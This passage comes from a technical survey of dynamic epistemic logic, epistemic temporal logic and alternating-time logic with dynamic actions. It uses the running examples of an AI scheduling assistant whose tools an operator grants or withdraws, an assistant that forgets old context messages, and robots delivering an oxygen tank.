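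Newer work tries to avoid the reduction. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) presents a proof system that keeps events in the proof and tracks each world through the successive models in which it appears. Every theorem can be proved without *cuts*, which are steps that prove an intermediate formula and then discard it. An earlier system by Liu and Sano, with rules based on reduction axioms, needs cuts for some proofs when the relations are equivalence relations. The new system covers only events that leave the facts unchanged, so it does not yet apply to the withdrawal.

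Updating step by step doesn't remove the problem of size, either. If the operator may or may not withdraw each of ten tools and the assistant notices none of it, ten product updates turn one world into 1,024, one for each combination of tools, as in a fixed-run model. The model can be smaller when agents learn what happened. If everyone sees each change, the modeller can discard the worlds that nobody considers possible, and only one remains. Checking a formula with event models is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With public announcements alone, it takes polynomial time.

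### How much an event can change

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi study events that can change facts as well as information. Their main result is that for almost any two finite epistemic models with the same agents, each with a designated actual world, some event turns the first into the second, or into a model that satisfies the same formulas as the second. The result is restricted to models that differ over only finitely many basic statements, and no event can give consistent beliefs to an agent that already believes everything.

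The proof is simplest when every agent considers the actual world possible. First, a public announcement describes the current situation so completely that only one world remains. The second step applies an event model that has one event for each world in the target model, with the same links between them. Each event's postconditions set the facts to their values in the corresponding world. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi also show how to combine the two steps into one.

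It follows that for any consistent formula, some event can make it true, provided that the agents mentioned in the formula start with consistent beliefs. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi call this result both strong and weak. It is weak because the present situation doesn't limit what can happen next. For verification, a DEL model of an assistant's current situation therefore guarantees almost nothing about the future until it is combined with a list of allowed events. The operator still has to supply this list, as in a fixed-run model, but can revise it between events.

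An event that assigns a formula to a statement can be replaced by several events that only assign "true" or "false". For example, "reverse the permission p" becomes two events, one that requires p and makes it false, and another that requires ¬p and makes it true. No agent can tell the two apart. An event that changes n statements may need 2ⁿ versions. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi advise against building models this way in practice.

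They also show that a sequence of updates, each changing one statement, can reproduce any event that changes several at once. The sequence first stores the new values in auxiliary statements so that an early change doesn't affect a later one. A series of single changes can therefore produce the same final model as an operator's simultaneous replacement of `send_mail` by `book_room`. But in an intermediate model the assistant may have both tools or neither, which matters if it can act before the series ends.

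### Adding and removing agents

The events described so far don't change which agents exist. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) extends event models to *agent-update frames*, in which events can add and delete agents. In its models, an agent exists at a world if it considers at least one world possible there. An agent can therefore exist at some worlds and not others, and one agent can believe that another exists when it doesn't.

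Besides its usual relation between events, each agent in an agent-update frame has an addition relation and a deletion relation. Worlds and facts change as in product update. The new links of agent a come from three sources:

- **Unforgotten.** Links that ordinary product update would create remain, except where the deletion relation removes them.
- **Ascribed.** If event u adds a by an addition link to event v, then a considers (s, v) possible at (s, u). The modeller can use v to give the new agent specific beliefs.
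- **Inherited.** If u adds a, then a also considers (t, u) possible at (s, u) whenever some *observer* of u considered t possible at s. An observer is an agent that recognises u when it occurs.

If u both adds and deletes the same agent, the deletion takes priority. The final relation also includes a direct link wherever two or more links form a chain.

A newcomer inherits only the beliefs that all observers share. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a new warden arrives at a student dormitory. The guard believes a statement p but the residents don't, so the warden inherits no belief about p. The observers learn nothing from the newcomer.

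An event can also update the beliefs of only some agents. When John leaves the dormitory and only the residents of his hall, the warden and the guard notice, the other residents still believe that he is there. The paper's longest example is the children's story *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse tells a fox about a monster that the mouse has invented. After the update, the fox believes that the gruffalo exists, but the mouse does not believe it.

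Suppose the operator starts a second assistant just after withdrawing `send_mail`, while the first assistant is unsure whether it still has the permission. If the operator and the first assistant both observe the arrival, the second assistant inherits the links of both, so it is also unsure, even though the operator knows the answer. This default is hard to justify for a software agent. A new assistant starts with the instructions and memory that the developer loads into it, and a modeller who knows these should represent them directly. Inheritance is more useful when the modeller knows little about the newcomer, such as a stranger who joins a chat group, one of the paper's examples.

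Singh and colleagues give reduction axioms for the extended logic and prove them complete. They also claim that checking a formula takes polynomial time if the language has no operator for a choice between events. This is hard to reconcile with a result they cite, that the problem is already PSPACE-hard for ordinary event models in the same restricted language, even if all the relations are equivalence relations.

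### Who knows what the others can notice?

In the first version of the withdrawal, the operator knows afterwards that the assistant doesn't know whether it still has permission. It wasn't part of the story that the operator knew what the assistant could notice. The conclusion comes from the event model. Its links describe what each agent can tell apart, and product update applies those links in every world. Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, object that this makes the event model effectively common knowledge.

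In their example, Carl announces in French whether a company policy has passed. Bob speaks French and Anne does not. An event model can represent this with two events, "passed" and "not passed", which Bob can tell apart and Anne can't. The model correctly implies that Bob learns the answer and Anne does not. But it also implies that Anne knows Bob has learnt it, even if she doesn't know whether he speaks French.

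The modeller can fix this by adding worlds in which Bob doesn't speak French, along with a third event for an announcement that he fails to understand. But if Anne speaks French, the third event is wrong, because it leaves her unsure of something she has heard and understood. The modeller has to split it into two, one for each thing Carl might have said. If Bob is also unsure whether Anne speaks French, the modeller needs still more events. Each time, the modeller copies information from the worlds into the events, and a small change in what the agents know about one another can require a new event model.

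Nalls and Bjorndahl instead let an agent's ability to tell events apart vary between worlds. Each agent j has a function fⱼ that assigns to each world w a relation fⱼ(w) between events. After the update, j considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) if it considered v possible at w and the pair (e, f) belongs to fⱼ(w). Two events are enough for every version of the story. In worlds where Bob speaks French, his relation links each event only to itself, and in the other worlds it links the two events to each other. An ordinary event model is the special case in which fⱼ(w) is the same in every world.

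The repair also works for the withdrawal. The model starts with two possible worlds, one where the assistant's client subscribes to change notifications and one where it doesn't. The assistant knows which world is actual, but the operator doesn't. The assistant can tell `withdraw` from `nothing` if and only if its client subscribes. After `withdraw`, the operator therefore knows that the permission is gone but not whether the assistant knows this. An ordinary event model gives the same result only if it has separate withdrawal events for subscribed and unsubscribed clients.

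Nalls and Bjorndahl impose two conditions so that the relations remain equivalence relations. Each fⱼ(w) must itself be an equivalence relation, and fⱼ(w) must equal fⱼ(v) whenever agent j cannot tell w from v. The second condition means that agents know what they can notice. A language model often doesn't know whether the client it runs in has a subscription, so the repair doesn't cover this case, which still needs the larger event model.

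The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the separation of events from worlds as a strength. In its example, Ann may have looked at Bob's card, and the event model includes the event that she saw a white card, even though Bob knows that his card is red. Including this event is harmless because its precondition rules it out in every world Bob considers possible, and the same event model also works when Bob knows less. Preconditions can rule out events based on facts about the cards, but they can't express differences in what agents are able to notice unless the modeller splits the events.

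Nalls and Bjorndahl concede that a large enough event model can represent their examples, so the disagreement is more about convenience and the risk of mistakes than about what DEL can express. The objection is partly valid for deployed assistants, because what an assistant notices depends on subscriptions and stored lists, which are part of its configuration and differ between clients. The published repair only partly addresses this. Its events change no facts, so modeling the withdrawal above also requires van Ditmarsch and Kooi's postconditions, and Nalls and Bjorndahl prove nothing about that combination. Each new world (w, e) also keeps the relation fⱼ(w), so the repair cannot represent an event, such as opening a subscription, that changes what an agent is able to notice later.

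## Do the two kinds of model describe the same agents?

We can compare DEL with interpreted systems by keeping every model that product update produces and connecting each world to the worlds that come from it. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) does this and identifies which fixed-run models result. Every agent in those models has a clock and never forgets, so standard DEL covers only some of the agents that interpreted systems can describe. The papers on this comparison don't discuss language models, so applying their results to the scheduling assistant is an inference.

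### From updates to a forest of histories

The comparison uses *epistemic temporal logic* (ETL), a logic of knowledge over branching histories. An ETL model has four parts:

- a set of events;
- a set H of *histories*, which are finite sequences of events, such that every non-empty initial part of a history in H is also in H;
- for each agent i, a relation ∼ᵢ between histories that look the same to i;
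- a rule that says which basic statements are true at each history.

If *h* is a history and *e* is an event, *he* is the history *h* followed by *e*. Knowledge works as in an epistemic model, with histories in place of worlds. The formula ⟨*e*⟩φ is true at *h* if *he* belongs to *H* and φ is true at *he*. Unlike [*e*]φ, it is false when *e* cannot occur. ETL models and interpreted systems can be converted into equivalent models of the other kind, so results about one carry over to the other.

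To turn DEL into ETL, we treat the worlds of the first epistemic model as histories of length one. Each product update adds a layer and computes its links and facts. The world (w, e) in that layer becomes the history w followed by e. Every starting world grows into a tree, and the trees form a forest. In the example where the assistant cannot tell `withdraw` from `nothing`, the first layer contains only w, the second has two histories and the third has four. The assistant cannot tell apart any two histories in the same layer.

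Van Benthem and colleagues show that if every event may occur whenever its precondition is true, each DEL formula has the same truth value at a starting world as it had in the original model. Plain DEL therefore corresponds to a fixed-run model in which any event that the language can describe may come next, so a DEL model on its own guarantees little about the future.

### Protocols restrict what may happen

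In DEL, a *protocol* is a set of permitted event sequences that includes every initial part of each sequence in it. In an interpreted system, a protocol instead assigns actions to an agent's local states. Suppose an MCP client fetches its tool list only after a change notification, and treat the notification and the fetched list as public announcements. The DEL protocol permits "the list has changed", alone or followed by "`send_mail` is gone". `send_mail` may already be gone before the notification, but no permitted sequence begins with that announcement.

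Without a protocol, someone can announce a statement if and only if it is true. With a protocol, announcements must still be true, but some true statements can't be announced. Announcing P and then Q is also no longer interchangeable with a single announcement that combines them, because the protocol may permit the two steps but not the combined one.

Let ⊤ be a statement that is always true, so that ⟨A⟩⊤ means "someone can announce A now". The axiom for knowledge becomes:

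⟨A⟩Kᵢφ ↔ ⟨A⟩⊤ ∧ Kᵢ(⟨A⟩⊤ → ⟨A⟩φ)

In plain announcement logic, ⟨A⟩⊤ can be replaced by A, and repeated rewriting removes every announcement from a formula. Under a protocol, ⟨A⟩⊤ stays in the formula, because the present facts don't determine whether the protocol permits A. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore could not prove completeness by rewriting, and instead built a model directly from consistent sets of formulas. They also showed that an algorithm can decide whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable.

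A *uniform* protocol is the same at every starting world, and all the agents know it. A *state-dependent* protocol may differ between starting worlds, so agents can learn from an announcement even if they already knew its content. Suppose the assistant knows that the user is at her desk and that the operator mentions this only when `send_mail` is broken, but doesn't know whether the tool works. If the operator mentions the desk, the assistant learns that the tool is broken, even though the remark is true in both worlds.

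Protocols that list sequences of events are *extensional*. An *intensional* protocol is a rule that selects the next event based on the current model, such as "if the assistant doesn't know that `send_mail` is gone, notify it; otherwise do nothing". According to *Intensional Protocols for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extensional protocols rely on an external clock, whereas intensional ones react to the current state. An extensional protocol can therefore require different events at steps three and four even if nothing has changed in between. An intensional rule can do this only if the modeller adds a counter to the model. However, the notification rule covers any number of failed attempts, while a list needs a separate sequence for each number.

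An intensional rule resembles a knowledge-based program. If it tests only what agents know now, it avoids the circularity that Halpern and Moses encountered. Past events have already determined the current model, so the result of the test cannot depend on what the rule does next. Operators' software often consists of rules that react to conditions, so the intensional form seems to describe it more naturally.

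### The representation theorem

Van Benthem and colleagues give five conditions that characterise the ETL models DEL generates. Below, h ∼* h′ means that a chain of links, possibly belonging to different agents, leads from h to h′.

- *Synchrony*: if h ∼ᵢ h′, then h and h′ have the same length. Every agent always knows how many events have occurred.
- *Perfect recall*: if he ∼ᵢ h′e′, then h ∼ᵢ h′. If an agent can't tell two histories apart now, it couldn't tell them apart one step earlier.
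- *Local no miracles*: if h₁e ∼ᵢ h₂e′, h ∼ᵢ h′ and h₁ ∼* h, then he ∼ᵢ h′e′, provided that he and h′e′ are both in H. If an agent fails to distinguish e from e′ in one place, these events can't help it distinguish histories in any connected place.
- *Local bisimulation invariance*: if h ∼* h′, the two histories are bisimilar and e can follow h, then e can follow h′. Two histories are *bisimilar* if the same basic statements are true at both and every history that an agent considers possible at one has a bisimilar counterpart that the agent considers possible at the other. Whether an event can occur therefore depends only on the facts and on what agents know about the facts and about one another.
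- *Propositional stability*: events do not change basic statements. Van Benthem and colleagues remark that they could drop this condition by allowing events that change facts.

By the theorem, every ETL model generated by an epistemic model and a uniform protocol satisfies all five conditions. Conversely, if an ETL model satisfies all five, some epistemic model and uniform protocol generate it, provided that for every event e and every length n, only finitely many histories of length n can continue with e. For state-dependent protocols, an epistemic model and a protocol generate an ETL model if and only if it satisfies synchrony, perfect recall, local no miracles and propositional stability.

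The first direction of the proof follows from the definition of product update. No link crosses between layers, which gives synchrony. Two new worlds (w, e) and (v, f) look the same to an agent if and only if w and v did and the agent can't tell e from f. The "only if" half gives perfect recall, and the "if" half gives local no miracles. Bisimulation invariance follows from two facts. Two histories connected by a chain of links belong to the same epistemic model, so the protocol allows the same next events at both. The precondition of an event is a formula about facts and knowledge, so it has the same truth value at bisimilar histories.

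For the converse, we start with an ETL model and have to recover the epistemic model and the events:

1. The histories of length one, with their links and facts, become the starting epistemic model.
2. For each history that has no continuation, collect its initial parts and everything connected to them by chains of links. At each stage of this collection, build an event model from the last events of the histories there.
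3. In that event model, an agent cannot tell e from e′ if it cannot tell apart some two histories that end in e and e′.
4. The precondition of e is a formula that is true at exactly those histories of the previous stage that e can follow. Bisimulation invariance and the finiteness assumption guarantee that such a formula exists.

An induction on length then shows that the generated forest has the same links as the original model. Perfect recall ensures that product update reproduces every original link, and local no miracles ensures that it adds no others.

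The theorem requires finiteness because there may be no finite formula that defines an infinite set of histories, even when the set respects bisimilarity. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Pacuit (2007) stated an earlier version of the theorem without this assumption. With state-dependent protocols, neither finiteness nor bisimulation invariance is required, because the protocol specifies where each event can occur and preconditions are unnecessary.

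The theorem also explains why ordinary event models needed separate withdrawal events for subscribed and unsubscribed clients. The operator can't tell the two cases apart, so a link connects them. With a single withdrawal event, the assistant would confuse `withdraw` with `nothing` in one case but not the other, which would violate local no miracles.

### An interpreted system built for one formula

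In *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics* (2011), van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan start from a practical problem in studying the same relationship. They knew of only one model checker for DEL, called DEMO, while several, including MCMAS, worked on interpreted systems. DEMO took 1,864 seconds to check the Sum-and-Product riddle, in which one person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and both work out the numbers from each other's remarks about what they know. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem to operations on binary decision diagrams, and their checker, MCTK, took 90 seconds on the same computer.

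Entering a DEL problem into a checker for interpreted systems is not straightforward. In MCK, another such checker, a step can depend on basic facts but not on what an agent knows, because knowledge depends on other possible states that the checker may not have generated yet. The riddle needs steps that depend on knowledge, since its speakers announce what they know and don't know.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues start with an epistemic model, which has an actual world and equivalence relations, and one DEL formula. They extract a protocol from the formula, consisting of the sequences of events needed to evaluate it. Applying these events produces a forest, which they relate to an interpreted system whose transitions carry the names of events. An agent's local state in this system can be the set of forest states that look the same to the agent. Each "after event e" in the formula becomes "next,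 by event e". The translated formula is true in the interpreted system exactly when the original is true in the epistemic model.

If the assistant starts with two possible worlds, evaluating the formula "after the operator announces that `send_mail` is gone, the assistant knows it" requires an interpreted system with two starting states and one announcement. Evaluating a formula about a later announcement on `book_room` requires a second system with another step.

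Building the system for a single formula keeps the number of events manageable, even though an operator could announce infinitely many different statements. For public announcements, van Benthem and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't change whether the formula is true, because its truth depends only on announcements that occur in it, in sequences no longer than its deepest nesting of announcements. But the system may omit events that matter to another formula, and we can't use it to show that the assistant will always find out about a withdrawal, whatever the operator does next. To show that, the modeller has to choose a protocol that covers the operator's possible behaviour before choosing the formula.

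### Does the clock belong to the logic?

Synchrony is a strong assumption when messages can get lost. Van Benthem and colleagues describe an unreliable channel by three events: a message arrives, a message gets lost, or nobody sends one. The sender can't tell whether a message arrived or got lost, and the receiver can't tell a lost message from one that was never sent. In the forest, even if nobody sends anything, it becomes common knowledge that someone might have. The 1995 textbook on interpreted systems has a result in which the common knowledge of asynchronous agents doesn't change, because an agent that receives nothing need not know that a message might have been sent. An MCP client that misses a notification seems closer to the textbook's asynchronous agents.

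Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel argue in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic* that synchrony comes from the translation, not from DEL itself. If a model has a single world, and an event that can always occur changes nothing, then the model after the event is a copy of the model before it. DEL does not specify whether an agent notices that time has passed. In van Benthem and colleagues' forest, the agent does notice, because links never cross between layers.

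Dégremont and colleagues' alternative forest links h and he for agent i whenever e leaves i's information unchanged up to bisimilarity, then adds the links needed to make the relation an equivalence relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal aspects of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives the example of announcing p twice. The agent learns p from the first announcement and nothing from the second, so it can't tell whether one announcement has occurred or two.

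Dégremont and colleagues prove a representation theorem for this translation too. The two theorems can use the same conditions, except that the new one replaces synchrony with *no pure time perception*, which means that an agent whose information hasn't changed can't tell that an event has occurred. This supports their argument, since the other conditions, including perfect recall, hold under both translations.

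They also let the modeller choose between the two. A *clock tick function* specifies, for every history and next event, which agents notice that time has passed. The result is the synchronous forest if every agent always notices, and the asynchronous one if no agent ever does. The modeller can also give agents a tick whenever they act, so that an assistant always knows it has called a tool.

Without a clock, perfect recall needs a more careful definition: if he ∼ᵢ h′, then h ∼ᵢ h″ for some initial part h″ of h′, possibly h′ itself. The earlier condition compares histories only one step back on both sides, and Dégremont and colleagues give an asynchronous model that satisfies it even though an event makes the agent forget which of two trees it is in. The new definition refers to a whole history, but *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010) gives a version that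 examines only single steps, so the condition can be expressed in ETL with next-step operators.

The asynchronous translation is still limited. If relations represent knowledge, agents can't be mistaken, so an agent can miss an event only if it already considered the event's consequences possible. Dégremont and colleagues call this a severe restriction for realistic systems. Their own events change no facts, but suppose we apply their rule to the repeated withdrawal. The first time the operator might withdraw the permission, the assistant goes from knowing that it has permission to not knowing. This change lets it tell that a step has passed, even though it has received no message. After that its information stays the same, so it can't tell how many more steps have passed.

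Renne, Sack and Yap put time into the event models themselves. In *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014), worlds and events have a relation for "just before" as well as links for each agent. An update can contain *past states*, which carry old worlds into the new model so that it includes the past as well as the present. The paper gives conditions under which updates preserve certain properties. For example, the new model is synchronous if the old model and the update are both synchronous and the update preserves the recorded history. Ordinary DEL is limited to models that have all the properties the paper defines, while their framework can describe several relations between events and agents' sense of time in one logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the framework still describes the future only through updates, with no operator for a "tomorrow" already in the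 model.

### An assistant that drops old messages

Perfect recall holds under both translations, but a language-model assistant can easily violate it. Suppose the assistant's context has room for only one message, and the assistant has a clock, so that only memory is at issue. In run r, the user wants to approve every confirmation, and in run r′ she does not. At time 1, she tells the assistant her preference. At time 2, a message about the calendar replaces hers.

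| Time | Local state in r | Local state in r′ | Does the assistant know what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, no message) | (0, no message) | No |
| 1 | (1, "ask me first") | (1, "no need to ask") | Yes |
| 2 | (2, "Tuesday is free") | (2, "Tuesday is free") | No |

The two histories look the same to the agent at time 2 but different at time 1, so perfect recall fails. The other four conditions hold. The modeller can represent this in an ordinary interpreted system by removing the old message from the local state. The agent then no longer knows which history it is in, by the definition of knowledge. A real context is much larger, but the same thing happens once the user's message no longer fits and nothing else in the context records it.

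No sequence of standard product updates gives this forest. Product update links two new worlds only if the worlds they came from were linked, and at time 1 the link is gone. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) cites the general result that a standard DEL update always produces a *refinement* of the old model, which roughly means that every link in the new model comes from a link in the old one.

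This is compatible with van Ditmarsch and Kooi's result that some event turns almost any finite model into almost any other. Their events can imitate forgetting because they can change facts. Suppose one event makes "the user wants to approve" true, another makes it false, and the assistant can't tell which occurred. Afterwards it doesn't know what the user wants, just as in the table. But it still knows what she wanted before the event, and it considers it possible that she has changed her mind. The assistant in the table doesn't know what she wanted then, so a formula about the previous step distinguishes the two models.

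To represent forgetting directly, DEL needs a different rule for linking worlds. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Pacuit consider *generalised updates*, which keep the worlds (w, e) of product update but allow any rule for linking them. They show that perfect recall corresponds exactly to rules that link (w, e) to (v, f) only if w and v were linked before. For the assistant with room for one message, we can use a rule that breaks this condition by linking (w, e) to (v, f) whenever the assistant can't tell e from f, regardless of what it knew earlier. An assistant that keeps the last k messages needs a rule that compares the last k events.

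The new rule also changes the logic. What the assistant will know after an event no longer depends only on the worlds it considers possible now, because it may forget why it ruled out the others. The reduction axiom therefore needs an operator for "true at every world of the current model". The model must also keep the worlds that the assistant might consider possible again. If the modeller represents "ask me first" as an ordinary public announcement, the update deletes every world in which the user doesn't want to be asked, and no rule for links can restore those worlds. An event model with both possible messages avoids this problem, because each message keeps the worlds in which it is true.

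The choice of model affects what a proof shows. In a standard DEL model, once the assistant knows what the user wants, it continues to know this until her wish changes. A verifier using that model would approve a confirmation policy that depends on the assistant remembering her instruction, even though the actual assistant loses it at time 2. If the client replaces old messages with a summary, the summary becomes part of the local state. The assistant then remembers what the user wants if the summaries in r and r′ differ on this point, and forgets it if they are the same.

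## How can a model represent tools being granted or withdrawn?

In the DEL model, the operator withdrew the tool by making p false, where p is the basic statement "the assistant is permitted to use `send_mail`". Nothing in that model connected p with what the assistant could do next. Logics of strategic ability make this connection because their models list the actions each agent can choose in each state. Withdrawing a tool removes actions from some of these lists, and the modeller can then work out what the agents can still achieve.

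### What a group of agents can bring about

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) in 1997 to describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Its models are *concurrent game structures*, which are transition systems in which all agents act at the same time. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2016) gives the standard definition. Besides agents, states, actions and a labelling with basic statements, a structure has two functions:

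- The *availability function* d gives, for each agent a and state v, the nonempty set d(a, v) of actions that a can perform in v.
- The *transition function* o takes a state and a *joint action*, which consists of one available action for each agent, and returns exactly one next state.

The joint action determines the next state, so the modeller has to treat anything unpredictable as another agent. In the scheduling example, the mail server could be an agent that either delivers a message or returns it.

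An agent's *strategy* chooses one of the agent's available actions in each state. The strategies in this section are memoryless, so the choice depends only on the current state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next φ is true at a state if the agents in group A have strategies that make φ true in the next state whatever the other agents do. The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" combine with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in the same way. If the server can return every message, ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩ eventually delivered is false, but ⟨⟨assistant, server⟩⟩ eventually delivered may still be true. If the group is empty (∅), no agent has to follow a strategy, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always φ means that φ stays true in every possible run.

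The availability function in ATL never changes, but it can make different actions available in different states. A modeller can therefore still include the configuration in the state, as in any fixed-run model, but the model then needs one copy of the other facts for each set of tools.

### Granting and revoking an action

Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, instead let a formula change the availability function. Their logic, ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), adds three constructions to ATL:

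- has(a, α) is true at v if agent a can perform action α there.
- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means "after all agents in A receive α wherever φ is true, ψ is true".
- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ means "after all agents in A lose α wherever φ is true, ψ is true".

To evaluate a grant at v, we find every state where φ is true in the current model, add α to the actions available to each agent in A at those states, and check ψ at v in the new model. The update takes no time and doesn't change the states, their labels or the transition function.

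A grant can have an effect only if the model already contains the transitions that α would produce. Galimullin and colleagues therefore extend the transition function to give an outcome for every joint action, including those the agents cannot currently perform. The availability function determines which of these transitions are *enabled*, so a grant enables transitions and a revocation disables them.

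An operator can enforce an instruction by revoking a tool conditionally. To make the assistant ask the user before confirming, the operator can revoke `send_mail` in all states where the user has not approved. After this update, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ (approved releases ¬mailed) is true if nobody has sent the mail yet and only this tool can send it. "φ releases ψ" means that ψ is true up to and including the first position where φ is true, or forever if φ never becomes true.

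A revocation cannot leave an agent without any action. If an update would remove every action that an agent has in some state, the agent keeps all of them there. Researchers call this requirement *reasonableness*. It guarantees that every state has a successor, but it can have effects an operator wouldn't expect. If `send_mail` is the assistant's only action in some state, revoking it there does nothing, so the modeller should also give the assistant an action for waiting. If the assistant has exactly two tools, revoking both at once removes neither, whereas revoking them one after the other removes the first. Galimullin and colleagues mention an alternative rule that would still remove some of the actions, but it requires ranking the actions by priority.

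### Two robots and an oxygen tank

In the paper's main example, two robots carry an oxygen tank for Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. There are three areas, arranged in a circle. The tank is heavy, so it moves only if both robots go in the same direction.

| Where the tank is | Both go left | Both go right |
|---|---|---|
| Salon | Balcony | Bob's room |
| Balcony (warm) | Bob's room | Salon |
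| Bob's room | Salon | Balcony |

Robot r₁ can go left or right, but r₂ cannot turn and can only go left. From the salon, the robots can still reach Bob by going left twice, so ⟨⟨r₁, r₂⟩⟩ eventually atBob is true. But this route takes the oxygen tank across the warm balcony, and oxygen tanks should be kept out of the heat.

Giving r₂ the action *right* makes the direct route possible. Let ⊤ be a statement that is always true. Then the formula [⊤ : right → {r₂}]⁺ ⟨⟨r₁, r₂⟩⟩ next atBob is true in all three areas. From the salon both robots go right, and from the balcony both go left. If the tank is already in Bob's room, they keep it there by choosing opposite directions.

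The robots could still take the warm route, so the paper adds a revocation. After r₂ receives *right*, r₁ loses *left* wherever the tank is not in Bob's room:

[⊤ : right → {r₂}]⁺ [¬atBob : left → {r₁}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ (atBob releases ¬warm)

This formula is true in the salon, where r₁ can now only go right. The tank moves to Bob's room if r₂ also goes right and otherwise stays where it is, so it cannot reach the balcony before it has reached Bob. The formula does not guarantee that the tank reaches Bob, since r₂ can keep it in the salon by always going left. The revocation without the grant would be equally safe, but the tank would never leave the salon, because r₁ could only go right and r₂ only left.

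### Why ATL cannot express a grant

Reduction axioms turn a DEL formula about an event into a formula about the current model. No such translation exists from ATL-D to ATL. To prove this, Galimullin and colleagues compare two models with one agent a and two actions, α and β:

- G₁ has a single state v, where p is true. The agent can perform both actions, and both lead back to v.
- G₂ has a state v, where p is true, and a state w, where p is false. The agent can perform only α, which leads from v back to v. The disabled action β would lead from v to w.

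The formula [⊤ : β → {a}]⁺ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next ¬p is false at v in G₁, which has no state where p is false. It is true at v in G₂, because the grant enables the transition to w, where p is false. But every ATL formula has the same truth value at v in both models, because ATL formulas depend only on enabled transitions, and in both models these forever keep the agent in a state where p is true. So no ATL formula is equivalent to the one with the grant. This means that even a complete ATL description of what an assistant can do today doesn't determine what it could do with one more tool.

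ATL cannot express revocations either, because its formulas do not mention actions by name. Suppose action α leads from state v back to v, action β leads from v to state w, and the agent has both. If we swap the names of the two actions, no ATL formula changes its truth value. But revoking β keeps the agent in v in the original model and forces it to move to w in the renamed one.

The paper also claims that grants and revocations cannot replace each other. Its proof that revocations cannot express grants reuses G₁ and G₂ and has a small gap. The language with revocations but no grants still contains has(a, β), which is true in G₁ and false in G₂. Disabling β in G₁ as well repairs the proof.

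### What an agent learns from a new action

The epistemic version, ATEL-D, adds the operator Kₐ and, for each agent, an equivalence relation linking the states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions available in any two linked states. Its strategy must also be *uniform*, meaning that the agent chooses the same action in both.

An agent must have the same available actions in any two states it cannot tell apart, so granting it a tool can give it information. Suppose an agent cannot tell v from v′, and φ is true at v but not at v′. If the agent receives a new action wherever φ is true, its available actions now differ between the two states. The model can then no longer link them as indistinguishable, so the agent learns whether φ holds.

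In ATEL-D, an update that grants or withdraws an action can also inform agents whose own actions don't change. The update has the form φ : α → A, B. The agents in A receive or lose action α wherever φ is true, and everyone in A or B learns whether φ is true. To build the new model, we delete every link these agents have between a state where φ is true and a state where it is false. If B contains all agents, whether φ is true becomes public. If A is also empty, no actions change, and the update is a public announcement of whether φ is true, much like an event in DEL.

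In the continuation of the oxygen-tank example, neither robot is sure where it is. Robot r₁ measures Wi-Fi signal strength, which is high only in Bob's room. Robot r₂ has a temperature sensor, which identifies only the balcony. The tank is in the salon.

| Update | Areas r₁ cannot tell apart | Areas r₂ cannot tell apart | Can they reach Bob in one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Salon and balcony | Salon and Bob's room | No |
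| r₂ receives *right* everywhere, and both robots are informed | Salon and balcony | Salon and Bob's room | No |
| r₂ receives *right* outside Bob's room | Salon and balcony | None | No |
| r₂ receives *right* only in the salon, and r₁ is informed | None | None | Yes |

The unconditional grant gave the robots a strategy when they knew where they were, but it isn't enough here. Its condition is true everywhere, so they learn nothing from the fact that it holds. Robot r₁ should go right if the tank is in the salon and left if it is on the balcony, and no uniform strategy does both. Under the third update, r₂ learns where it is, but r₁ still has the same problem. The fourth condition is true only in the salon, so both robots learn that they are there. They know in advance that this update would work, so either of them could ask an administrator for it.

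Their uncertainty matters only for the quick route. If both robots always go left, the tank reaches Bob from any of the three areas, and neither needs to know where it is.

These results assume that a strategy counts as successful only if it works from every state the robots consider possible. Galimullin and colleagues explain the example this way, but their definition, taken from ATL-D, covers only runs that start from the actual state. Under that definition, "both always go right" would count as a successful strategy after the unconditional grant, even though the robots could not know that it would work. Anyone implementing the logic has to choose between the two readings.

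An agent learns the condition even if it already had the action or if the attempt to remove the action fails. The paper also describes a variant in which agents infer the condition from a change in their own actions. This variant keeps the link between two states if the agent already had the action in both, but it cannot express public announcements in general.

ATEL-D cannot represent a secret change of tools. Even if B is empty, r₁ knows after the unconditional grant that r₂ can go right, because r₂ has this action in every state of the new model. In a conditional grant, only the truth of the condition can stay hidden. Agents also always know which actions they have, since Kₐhas(a, α) is equivalent to has(a, α). This assumption fails for an assistant whose client still lists a withdrawn `send_mail`, so the modeller has to leave the action available and make it fail, as in interpreted systems.

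### Checking an update and finding one

Model checking ATL-D is P-complete, so it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, and it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Model checking ATL is also P-complete, so adding updates does not move the problem into a harder class. The algorithm for ATL-D builds an updated model for each update in the formula and applies the ATL procedure to it. The original ATL algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula, according to *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008).

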